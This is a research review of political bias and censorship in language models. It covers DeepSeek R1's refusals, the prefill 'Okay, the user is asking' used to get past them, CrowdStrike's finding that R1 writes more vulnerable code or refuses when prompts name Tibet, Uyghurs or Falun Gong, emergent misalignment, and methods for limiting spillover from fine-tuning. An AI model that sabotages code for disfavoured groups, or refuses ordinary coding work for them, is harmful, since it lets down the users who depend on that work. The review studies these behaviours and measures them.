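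The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so they couldn't use these questions to measure how often it censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects. But they saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. When they translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

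Other Chinese models censored far fewer of the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. This doesn't show that QwQ is uncensored, because the researchers chose the questions to fit R1 and the count of 13 includes only clear refusals. QwQ was much stricter on its official website than when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves.

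In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found much less censorship in R1. They used DeepSeek's own service to ask it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but its answer contained none. None of 20 topics unrelated to China had either problem, but even at the 11.1% rate, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about 10% of the time.

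The two studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. A stock answer about Taiwan still contains the word "Taiwan", so a keyword count would treat it as uncensored. The 646 topics also include many milder subjects, such as technology and the environment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* found higher rates because it tested smaller versions of R1, but that paper's main results are for the full model, and the smaller versions hardly censored anything.

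Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without censorship. They prompted DeepSeek-V3 with R1's reasoning and compared V3's reply with R1's answer. Words such as "government" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answers, which the researchers interpret as suppression. The evidence is weak, partly because V3 censors too. The missing words also included "comment", "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may sometimes have been reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the question.

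### Whether censorship training spreads

Naseh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment similar to the tests of political spillover. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, mixed with up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan after training with ten censored answers, and 95.5% after training with 30.

The training also increased censorship on other sensitive Chinese subjects, although by less than on Taiwan. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the model skipped its reasoning more often. Skipping the reasoning doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong, and the model's scores on three mathematics and science tests showed no consistent decline.

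Chen and colleagues' experiments on diluted political data did not settle whether a few slanted examples in a dataset of about a thousand would have an effect. For censorship, ten examples were enough to have one. But a stock answer without reasoning is probably easier to learn than an opinion, because it takes the same form on every subject. The model may have learned when to use that form without adopting a wider political outlook.

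Separate evidence suggests that some Chinese models represent government positions on different subjects in a shared way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A crosscoder is a network that learns one set of features from the activations of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some of these features for each model to make it easier to find what the models did not share.

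One feature found only in Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese government. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989. Increasing the feature's activity made the model produce propaganda, and reducing it led to a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts on controversial subjects, changing the feature moved Qwen's answers towards or away from the government's positions but had almost no effect on Llama's. Increasing it made Qwen write about the Chinese Communist Party even on prompts about other countries, so it isn't a general propaganda feature.

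The researchers found this feature every time they trained the crosscoder, while narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared only in some runs. They found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek built that model on a version of Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

This supports a version of the direction explanation in which the opinion bundle belongs to a government instead of a party. It doesn't show that censorship training created the feature, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin. Pretraining text could have contributed. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, which they attribute to government influence on the available text. Llama also had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism.

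### Retraining R1 to answer

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions in *R1dacted*. Perplexity says the model kept R1's reasoning ability, and Lin reports the same of retrained versions of R1 in general. Lin also reports that other groups have removed censorship by editing or compressing the weights while largely preserving benchmark scores.

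The retraining may have made answers on the censored subjects less accurate. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. This worked for 97.86% of the questions, so the censorship had left much of R1's knowledge intact. They then compared R1's answers with R1-1776's on 600 questions. OpenAI's o3 judged the original R1 more accurate in 62.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 in 58.2%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

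These differences are too large to be chance, but the judges were language models, which may make factual mistakes. None of these tests measured whether retraining also changed R1's opinions on subjects outside China. A company that removes censorship from a model should test for that too, because the new answers used for retraining are also political.

### CrowdStrike's test of code security

CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of R1, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant context to the system prompt, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It used 121 combinations of context, including one with no added context, and ran each task five times with each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It gave other models the same prompts.

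Without added context, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer.

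In a follow-up, researchers asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. One of the resulting sites worked but had an administration page that anyone could open. Every site R1 built for this request had severe flaws, while the versions for a football fan club had milder ones.

CrowdStrike compares the 27.2% figure with a baseline that mentions neither an industrial control system nor Tibet. A fairer baseline would mention an industrial control system but no location, so that Tibet was the only difference. CrowdStrike seems to have run this test, based on its list of contexts, but didn't publish the result.

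Chance is also hard to rule out, because the 30,250 prompts gave only 250 answers for each combination of contexts. If the baseline also had 250, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, and one or two of the other 120 combinations would be expected to show a rise this large by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't report the combined rate for all answers mentioning each name, which would be much stronger evidence.

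An LLM judge scored the code, and on 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). If the judge made the same mistakes in every context, the difference between contexts would mostly look smaller than it is. But if the judge could see that some code was for critical infrastructure, it might have graded that code more strictly. Hiding the context from the judge would prevent this.

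CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding such risks. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and the public weights make one possible. The results apply only to R1 and a smaller version of it. CrowdStrike warns that other models could have similar biases and mentions two later Chinese releases, Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but gives no results for either.

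### Is it emergent misalignment?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that pro-government training may have taught the model to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, and that the model then behaves badly when those names appear. R1's training data is unknown, and the study didn't include a version of R1 without censorship training.

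The insecure-code experiment produced broad hostility, whereas R1's code got worse only when certain words were in the prompt. R1 could still be a case of emergent misalignment, because Dubiński and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can be limited to prompts that resemble the training data. If so, R1 should also give other harmful answers when those words appear, such as dangerous medical advice to a Uyghur user. CrowdStrike reports only on code, so its results don't show whether this happens.

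At least three other explanations are plausible. One is that R1 learned negative associations with the names from ordinary pretraining text. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, includes the Islamic State among the groups that got worse code. If the summary is right, the effect isn't limited to groups that only the Chinese government opposes.

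Another possible explanation is that R1 leans towards refusing a request and writes less careful code when it doesn't refuse outright. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors a question, and CrowdStrike found that reasoning models write more secure code on average. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, is evidence against this explanation. It censored only 0.15% of the questions in *R1dacted*, yet CrowdStrike says its code often showed even more extreme biases than R1's.

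The effect could also come from pretraining text about conflict zones. If that text mostly connects a place with unrest and improvised technology, a model may write the kind of code it associates with such places. Models from any country could then show the effect, and it would extend to conflicts that don't interest Chinese censors. CrowdStrike reports the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without trigger words, so we can't test this explanation with its published results.

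To tell these explanations apart, researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open model on censored answers about Tibet and the Uyghurs, and another on factual answers to the same questions. They would then give both copies the coding tasks, once with these names in the prompt and once with the names of ordinary places. The table shows the result expected under each explanation when the prompt contains a censored name.

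| Explanation | Copy trained on censored answers | Copy trained on factual answers | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | More flaws | No change | Harmful answers on other subjects when the names appear |
| Partial refusal | More flaws | No change | Flaws become rarer when researchers start the model's reasoning for it |
| Negative associations from pretraining | More flaws | More flaws | Same effect for the Islamic State |
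| Text about conflict zones | More flaws | More flaws | Same effect for conflict zones that Chinese censors ignore |

Researchers could run a quicker but less controlled test on existing models by giving R1 and R1-1776 the same coding tasks. If mentioning Tibet had much less effect on R1-1776's code, censorship training would be a likelier cause, although the retraining may have changed other things too. They could also compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with the Llama model DeepSeek started from. If the original Llama already wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, DeepSeek's training could not be the whole explanation.

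## Finding out whether the opinion bundles come from human text

Qwen's pro-government feature could have come from the text Alibaba used for pretraining or from later training, and the same uncertainty applies to American opinion bundles. Training GPT-4.1 on country music changed its answers about prison sentences. The obvious explanation is that musical taste and views on sentencing tend to go together in people, and that the model learned this from what people write. Assistant training or the wording of the questions could also have created the link.

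### How tightly people's opinions fit together

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse described "constraint", meaning how much knowing one of a person's opinions helps predict the others. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) explains his argument that constraint is weak in the general public and concentrated among the politically engaged. Most people form their opinions issue by issue. Later researchers attributed some of the apparent inconsistency to measurement error. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) adds that Converse assumed a single ideal belief system, so people whose opinions fit together in some other way would have looked incoherent.

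Recent surveys show a similar pattern. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 60,000 Americans to 46 policy questions. They coded each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and computed the variance of each person's answers, which is 0 if every answer is on one side and 1 if they split evenly. The median voter scored about 0.79, equivalent to 12 or 13 of the 46 answers going against their usual side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about nine such answers. Members of Congress were far more consistent, with a median of 0.19 on a similar measure of loyalty to their own party, which corresponds to breaking with the party on about 5% of votes.

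People's opinions predict each other only weakly overall, but some opinions on very different subjects are still correlated. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans to rate 64 statements. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58). Opinion bundles should differ between countries because parties divide over different issues, but most of the evidence comparing models with people comes from the United States.

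### How text could teach a tighter bundle

Politically engaged people probably write far more about politics than everyone else. Suppose a fifth of the public is engaged, and that opinions on immigration and guns correlate at 0.6 in this group and at 0.1 among everyone else. If the two groups have the same average opinions and the same spread, the correlation in the whole public is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Now suppose the engaged fifth writes 80% of the political text. The correlation in that text is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. A model that learned the text perfectly would then show a correlation two and a half times the public's.

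People also write about opinion bundles directly. An article that lists what Republicans believe describes a party platform, which is more consistent than the opinions of most Republicans.

If opinion bundles come from pretraining text, a pretrained model should have them before any assistant training. The bundles should also match the politics of the language and country the text comes from, and changing the text should change the bundles.

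### Comparing models' bundles with people's

*Out of One, Many* (2023) was an early attempt to compare a language model's opinions with people's. Argyle and colleagues described a person to the model and had it answer survey questions as that person. According to Ma and Powell, one of the tests was whether the correlations among the simulated answers matched those among real ones. Ma and Powell point out that the match could have come from similarly worded questions.

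To check this in their own experiment, they told GPT-4o how someone had answered one statement in each pair and asked it to predict the answer to the other. They repeated this for each of the five possible answers to the first statement. The model's estimated correlations closely matched the human ones (r = 0.77), and r was still 0.72 for pairs with dissimilar wording.

Most of GPT-4o's estimates were close to −1 or +1, while the human correlations ran from −0.65 to 0.76. The method causes part of this exaggeration because each estimate uses five predictions with almost no randomness. If the predicted answer rises steadily, the correlation is near 1 even when the rise is small. The ranking of the pairs is therefore better evidence than the size of the estimates.

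Bang and colleagues measured more carefully how much models exaggerate the links between opinions. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, and had the models answer as those people. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents' own. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents'. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

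This fits the idea that models learn from engaged writers, but it could also happen because the models are given only a short profile of each person. If a model gives nearly the same answers to everyone with the same profile, correlations between issues rise even if it learned the right links from text. Answers within each party did vary less than human answers, and for GPT-6.1-Sol the spread was less than half as large.

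The models could also portray people whose opinions were less closely correlated when the prompt described such people. Bang and colleagues first adjusted Qwen's simulated people to answer about as reliably as real ones. On one survey, plain profiles then gave correlations between opinions that were 1.66 times the human level. Adding invented traits, such as little interest in politics and specific departures from the party line, reduced this to 1.10 times. Models therefore seem to bundle opinions tightly by default when the prompt gives little information about a person.

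### Before and after assistant training

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. The comparison used the partisan direction that Tam had found in *The Amplifying Mirror* by training a classifier on tweets by members of Congress. The direction consists of the classifier's weights ŵ, one for each of the 4,096 activations at layer 18 of 32, and gives any new text a partisan score:

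s = h · ŵ

Here h is the list of activations for that text, and a higher score means the activations look more like those for a Republican's tweet.

Tam ran 84 unfinished sentences through both the pretrained model and the assistant. The pretrained model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the assistant's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the pretrained model continued in the organization's voice, while the assistant introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The pretrained model didn't lean consistently to one side. For example, it wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be a disaster.

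Tam concludes in the abstract that the pretrained model already has the partisan direction. The scores alone don't establish this, because Tam found the direction using only the assistant version. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the pretrained model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan without a new classifier trained on that model.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. Some of these were active in the pretrained model on some of the 84 sentences, but in the assistant all five were at zero on every sentence. Tam then pushed the activations of both versions along two of these features. The pretrained model had defended diversity programmes in the federal government, but when pushed along the anti-Biden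 feature, it called them "a joke". The assistant described them neutrally with or without the push.

A feature associated with attacks on Biden thus changed what the pretrained model wrote about diversity programmes. Opinion bundles depend on this kind of link between topics. Assistant training can't have created the link, because the model had only been pretrained. However, Tam ran this test on only 12 sentences, and the published examples cover few issues.

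Tam also concludes that assistant training cuts the connection between these features and the output, but the training may only weaken it. The push along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while an equally strong push along the full direction moved it by 12. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing along the full direction did make the assistant write partisan text. If the connection is only weakened, fine-tuning on a partisan opinion may only need to restore the connection to a bundle the model already has, rather than teach it a new one.

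### What assistant training adds

The main evidence for the rival view, that assistant training supplies the bundles, comes from Aldahoul and colleagues. They gave their survey questions to pretrained and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pretrained versions were mostly near the political centre, and their answers were at least as mixed as the median voter's. The assistant versions were further left, close to strong Democrats, and about as consistent as strong partisans. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found pretrained models near neutral and assistant versions further left.

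Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that assistant training makes a model's positions more coherent, but their variance measures how one-sided the answers are, not how closely they are linked. A model could answer as a committed liberal in half of its conversations and as a committed conservative in the rest. Its answers would look evenly mixed overall, yet within any conversation one opinion would predict all the others. Pretrained models may behave somewhat like this, because they can write for either side and the survey questions don't indicate which side to take. Researchers could find out without any training by putting one opinion in the prompt and checking whether the model's other answers shift to match it.

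The results show that assistant training makes a model favour one side. If the bundles already exist before that training, a general push to the left could be enough to produce consistent liberal answers. Otherwise, assistant training would have to teach the positions issue by issue.

Assistant training could also shape the opinion bundles, because its data contains political material. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the text used to train three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pretraining text, and by 6.3 and 4.5 times in two datasets used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant. But OLMo 3's positions already leaned the same way before assistant training, which mostly strengthened them.

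### Whether bundles follow the text's country and language

Ceron and colleagues also compared each model's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in its training text. The correlation was 0.92 for the pretrained OLMo 3. The stance in the text was weakest on law and order, and most of the models also showed only a weak stance on it.

The match between each model and its training text is less informative than it looks, because the four pretraining sets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Each model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. The study also compared average positions, which can agree even if the model has learned nothing about which opinions tend to be held by the same writer.

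Text from different countries would provide a stronger test, but there is little evidence so far. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models have a limited understanding of political views outside English and of multi-party systems. This could be because their training text covers these less, as the pretraining explanation would predict. But Ceron and colleagues cite work in which steering a model's politics in one language also changed its politics in others. A model may therefore apply one bundle of opinions, probably learned mainly from English, to countries where it doesn't fit.

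Researchers can use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their values and beliefs, to compare directly how opinions are linked in people and in models. According to Bang and colleagues, a 2026 study found that neither describing a person to a model nor fine-tuning it reproduced the correlations in this survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) uses the same survey to propose a measure of whether answers that go together in people also go together in models. The most useful test would take two opinions that go together in the United States but not in another country, and ask a model about both in each country's language. If the American link appeared in both languages, the model's bundle would not be following local politics.

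*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that when models are told which values to hold, some links between their values resemble those in humans. But these were basic values, and the links between them don't show which policies people in a given country tend to support together.

### Changing the text

If the opinion bundles come from human text, training on different text should produce different bundles. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) traced political bias from training text to a model's later uses. Ceron and colleagues cite it among studies that shifted a model's leaning slightly. In a small experiment, *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) trained GPT-2 further on Marxist text and found that the distances between political words inside the model changed. By the author's own account, the published examples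 are cherry-picked.

The best controlled manipulation of pretraining text concerned AI rather than party politics. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, whose pretraining text differed only in what it contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each pretrained model scenarios in which it had to choose between a harmful and an acceptable action.

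| Text about AI | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI affected the model's behaviour even in scenarios that none of them described, and the effect persisted after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So pretraining text can shape how a finished assistant behaves, at least on the subject of the text.

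Two other results make it harder to apply these findings to political bundles. After assistant training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one, so later training can reverse the effect of pretraining text. The documents about good behaviour also did not prevent emergent misalignment. They changed how the model behaved before fine-tuning, but apparently not how readily the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. A political version of the experiment would therefore need to measure spillover as well as the model's opinions before fine-tuning. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds.

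### Word association and machine-written answers

Simple word association can't explain most of the links. Ma and Powell's results held up for statements with little similarity in wording, and an opinion about guns shares few words with one about climate change. But wording has some influence. GPT-4o tended to overestimate the link between statements that sounded more closely related than they were, and to underestimate links that the wording didn't suggest. Graham and colleagues' right-trained models also preferred right turns, which is another sign that wording has an effect.

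Models may also rely on recognising a familiar partisan position. Aldahoul and colleagues' models gave consistent answers to survey questions, but when asked to vote on bills or decide Supreme Court cases, they sided with each party's usual position about equally often. The researchers say this is because descriptions of bills and cases rarely make clear which side is conservative. A bundle learned from public arguments would probably have this limit, because the model would have learned the positions people argue about but not how a party would vote on an obscure bill.

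Other gaps in the bundles have too many possible causes to be evidence for or against the pretraining explanation. For example, Terry's training on Southern sports teams did not produce a conservative tilt, and models have difficulty with authoritarian left-wing roles.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the bundles come from machine-written training answers. GPT-4 wrote the partisan answers that Chen and colleagues used, and models asked to speak for a partisan tend to give more typical answers than most real partisans would. A machine-written opinion about immigration could contain small cues to a whole ideology that a real person's opinion would lack, so fine-tuning on such answers could cause more spillover than fine-tuning on human opinions.

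Researchers could check this by collecting answers on immigration from survey respondents who oppose it and whose views on gun control are known. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on the answers from people who also oppose gun control, and another on the answers from people who support it. If both copies' views on guns shifted equally in the same direction, the link between the two issues would come from the model. If they shifted in different directions, the answers must contain clues to the writers' other views.

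### Reversing a bundle in the text

To find out whether pretraining text is enough to create a bundle, researchers would need to change only which opinions go together in the text. Invented issues would make this easier, because a model has no existing bundle for them. For example, people in a fictional country might argue about moving the capital to the coast and about starting the school year in spring. Researchers could write several million short letters and interviews in which each person discusses both issues.

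In one version of the text, most people who want to move the capital also want a spring start. In a second version, most of them oppose a spring start, and in a control version the two opinions are unrelated. All three versions contain the same arguments and the same number of people on each side of each issue, so they differ only in how the opinions are paired.

The researchers would continue pretraining three copies of a model, one on each version, and give all three the same assistant training. They would then fine-tune each copy only on answers in favour of moving the capital and measure how its answers about the school year change. If opinion bundles come from text, one copy should shift towards a spring start and another away from it, while the control should change little. If assistant training or word association creates the link, all three copies should shift in the same direction.

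The experiment could also test whether models exaggerate the link between opinions. If 70% of the people in the text follow the pattern but the model's answers follow it 95% of the time, the model itself, rather than engaged writers, has strengthened the link.

This experiment need not take much computing time. Pretraining one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but adding the documents only in the last 1% of training had almost as much effect on the finished assistant as including them throughout. A positive result would show that text can create a bundle strong enough to cause spillover. To connect this to American politics, researchers could take a model that has had no assistant training, fine-tune it on Chen and colleagues' immigration answers, and test it on guns. If the model's pretraining text also dated from before chat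 assistants, the bundle could not have come from assistant training or machine-written text.

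## Keeping a trained position to its target issue

A developer who trains a model to support rent control probably doesn't want its answers on guns to change too. Researchers have tested two remedies on political data: freezing some of the model's neurons during training, and mixing ordinary examples into the training set. Both reduced spillover but didn't eliminate it. Other methods from research on emergent misalignment might work better, but their effect on political spillover is unknown.

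### Prompting instead of training

A developer should first check whether a prompt is enough. Leakage is a convenient measure for comparing the options:

leakage = average size of the off-target shifts / size of the target shift

Leakage counts the size of each shift and ignores its direction, so a leftward shift on one issue can't cancel a rightward shift on another. A leakage of 0 means only the target issue moved, and a leakage of 1 means the other issues moved, on average, as far as the target. The table shows leakage for the economics data from Graham and colleagues, with few-shot prompting as the alternative to fine-tuning.

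| Economics answers | Target shift, five examples in prompt | Leakage | Target shift, fine-tuning | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Left-leaning | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

For the right-leaning data, the prompt produced nearly all of the shift on economics with less than a quarter of the leakage. For the left-leaning data, the two methods leaked almost equally. Five answers defending popular taste in music leaked even more, moving answers about music 0.17 to the left and answers in other categories by 0.11 to 0.22. Prompting alone therefore doesn't confine an opinion to its issue.

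These figures probably overstate how much a developer's prompt would affect other topics. Graham and colleagues wanted a demanding comparison for fine-tuning, so they told the model to keep the same perspective "across all topics — not just economics". They report that the prompt affects other topics less without this instruction. A developer would instead tell the model to apply the examples only to the target issue.

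A developer could also add the examples only when a question concerns the target issue. All other questions would then go to the unmodified starting model. The same method works with LoRA, since a program can add the correction BA for questions about rent control and leave it out for the rest. Errors are most likely to come from the classifier that sorts the questions, especially when a conversation moves from rent to taxes. Graham and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

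Prompting sometimes fails to change a model's answers even on the target issue. Including five example answers that expressed a snobbish appreciation of classical music in the prompt moved GPT-4.1's answers about music by only 0.02, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning. Long prompts also make every reply more expensive, and five examples can't convey a detailed position. In such cases, training may be the only practical choice.

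### Locating the political neurons

The most direct attempt to contain a trained opinion comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose study of political neurons appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2026. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers that produces one number, its activation, for each token of text. The researchers looked for neurons that fine-tuning on political answers changes, in five steps:

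1. For each of the six topics in Chen and colleagues' dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones.
2. They ran both copies on the same text and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer.
3. They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the two copies.
4. They selected about 5% of the neurons for each topic, those with the highest scores.
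5. They called a neuron "general" if they had selected it for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if they had selected it for a topic but not for all six.

The score is a root mean square difference:

S = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / T )

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the right-trained and left-trained copies, and the sum runs over all T answer tokens. A neuron with the same activations in both copies scores 0.

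Each topic's selection covered about 5% of the neurons, and the general group, which appeared in all six selections, covered 4.35%. Roughly 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were therefore general. If the selections had been unrelated, almost no neuron would have appeared in all six, so training on different topics changes many of the same parts of the model.

Those parts may not be political, because the score isn't adjusted for how active a neuron normally is. A neuron with large activations on all text could appear in every selection. The label "topic-specific" is also imprecise, because it includes neurons selected for five of the six topics.

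Better evidence comes from activation patching, which showed that the general neurons can cause a political shift across topics. In this test, Zhang and colleagues took the neurons' activity from a copy of the model trained to lean right and put it into the original model. They report that the neurons are in the middle and later layers of the four models they studied.

### Freezing the general neurons

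Zhang and colleagues based their remedy, InhibitFT, on this result. During fine-tuning, each weight's gradient determines how that weight changes. They set the gradients of the general neurons to zero, so those neurons kept their original weights while the rest of the model learned the right-leaning answers.

The researchers measured spillover as the root mean square of the shifts on the five topics outside the training data, so 0 would mean no spillover. The table gives this measure for Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, the researchers also froze randomly chosen neurons.

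| Trained on | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Fall from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 0.414 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 0.239 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.243 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 0.200 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 0.103 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.042 |

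The method nearly halved the spillover from training on crime but barely reduced the spillover from training on science. Freezing random neurons never helped, so the benefit depends on which neurons are frozen.

The paper's main claim is a 20% reduction in spillover. This appears to mean an absolute fall of about 0.2 on the lean scale, since the six falls in the table average 0.207 and the paper reports 20.6% for this model. Relative to the spillover from ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is about a third. It is between 35% and 40% for the other three models, so the 20% figure understates the method's effect. The 20.3% reported for Llama-3.2-3B doesn't match the paper's results, in which the falls average 0.152.

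The random control also shows roughly how noisy the results are. Freezing random neurons should change little, and in the other three models it never moved the error by more than 0.08. But for Llama-3.1-8B trained on race, it raised the error by 0.20, as much as the method's average benefit. That could be variation between training runs, or a mistake in the published number, since it is identical to the one for the economy. Either way, the 0.042 fall for science is too small to count as a success without repeated runs.

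When Zhang and colleagues froze more neurons by raising the selection threshold from 5% to 25%, the error after training on crime rose from 0.433 to 0.703. After training on science, it reached 0.602, higher than with no freezing. They suggest that selecting more neurons separates general from topic-specific ones less precisely. But the larger selection should still include the original general neurons, so this doesn't fully explain why the spillover returned. Perhaps the unfrozen neurons had to change more to fit the training answers, and so learned the broader political leaning.

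### What the freezing result leaves open

The error leaves out the target issue, so a model that learned nothing would score a perfect 0. Zhang and colleagues say that the trained position survived, and they chart the shifts on the target topics, but they don't report a number that combines target shift and spillover, as the leakage ratio would.

The researchers selected the general neurons using all six topics and then tested InhibitFT on the same six, so the results don't show whether freezing these neurons protects an issue that played no part in the selection, such as foreign policy. The study also included two outside questionnaires, the Political Compass and a 29-statement ideology test, but for the models trained with InhibitFT it reports only the grammar and relevance of the answers, not their political lean. Those two measures barely changed, but that is weak evidence that the models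 could still do mathematics or recall facts.

The evaluation pushed models towards taking sides, so ordinary users might see smaller shifts. The researchers prompted the models for "a leaning perspective" and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer left or right, with no neutral option. They tested freezing only with right-leaning training, mostly on models that started on the left, so the results don't show whether it would contain a leftward shift. They also don't show whether it would work in the much larger models that companies deploy, because all the models tested had between 3 and 8 billion weights.

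Finding the general neurons took 12 preliminary fine-tuned copies of each model and opposing answers on six topics. It also required access to the weights, so anyone fine-tuning through a service such as OpenAI's can't use the method.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Mixing in ordinary answers is much easier, and it works through a fine-tuning service. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on their 200 economics answers plus 200 ordinary answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. They kept the number of passes through the data the same, so the model was trained on each economics answer as many times as before.

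After left-leaning training, mixing cut the average off-target shift from 0.20 to 0.10, but all ten categories still moved by a statistically significant amount. After right-leaning training, it cut the average shift from 0.20 to 0.02, and only the environment (0.10) and science and technology (0.04) still moved significantly.

Mixing also reduced extreme answers in the right-trained model. Its extremity score on the hard-right prompts fell from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the starting model. Graham and colleagues also report that the left-trained model's extremity was essentially unchanged, but they measured this on the hard-right prompts, where that model wasn't extreme to begin with. They didn't repeat the hard-left prompts with the mixed models, so the effect of mixing on left-wing extremity is unknown.

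More importantly, they don't report how far the mixed models moved on economics. If right-leaning training with mixed data shifted economics by only 0.03, the spillover would be small because the training had failed. If it still shifted economics by 0.20, mixing would be a very effective way to limit spillover from that dataset. Running the existing economics test on the two mixed models would show which explanation is right.

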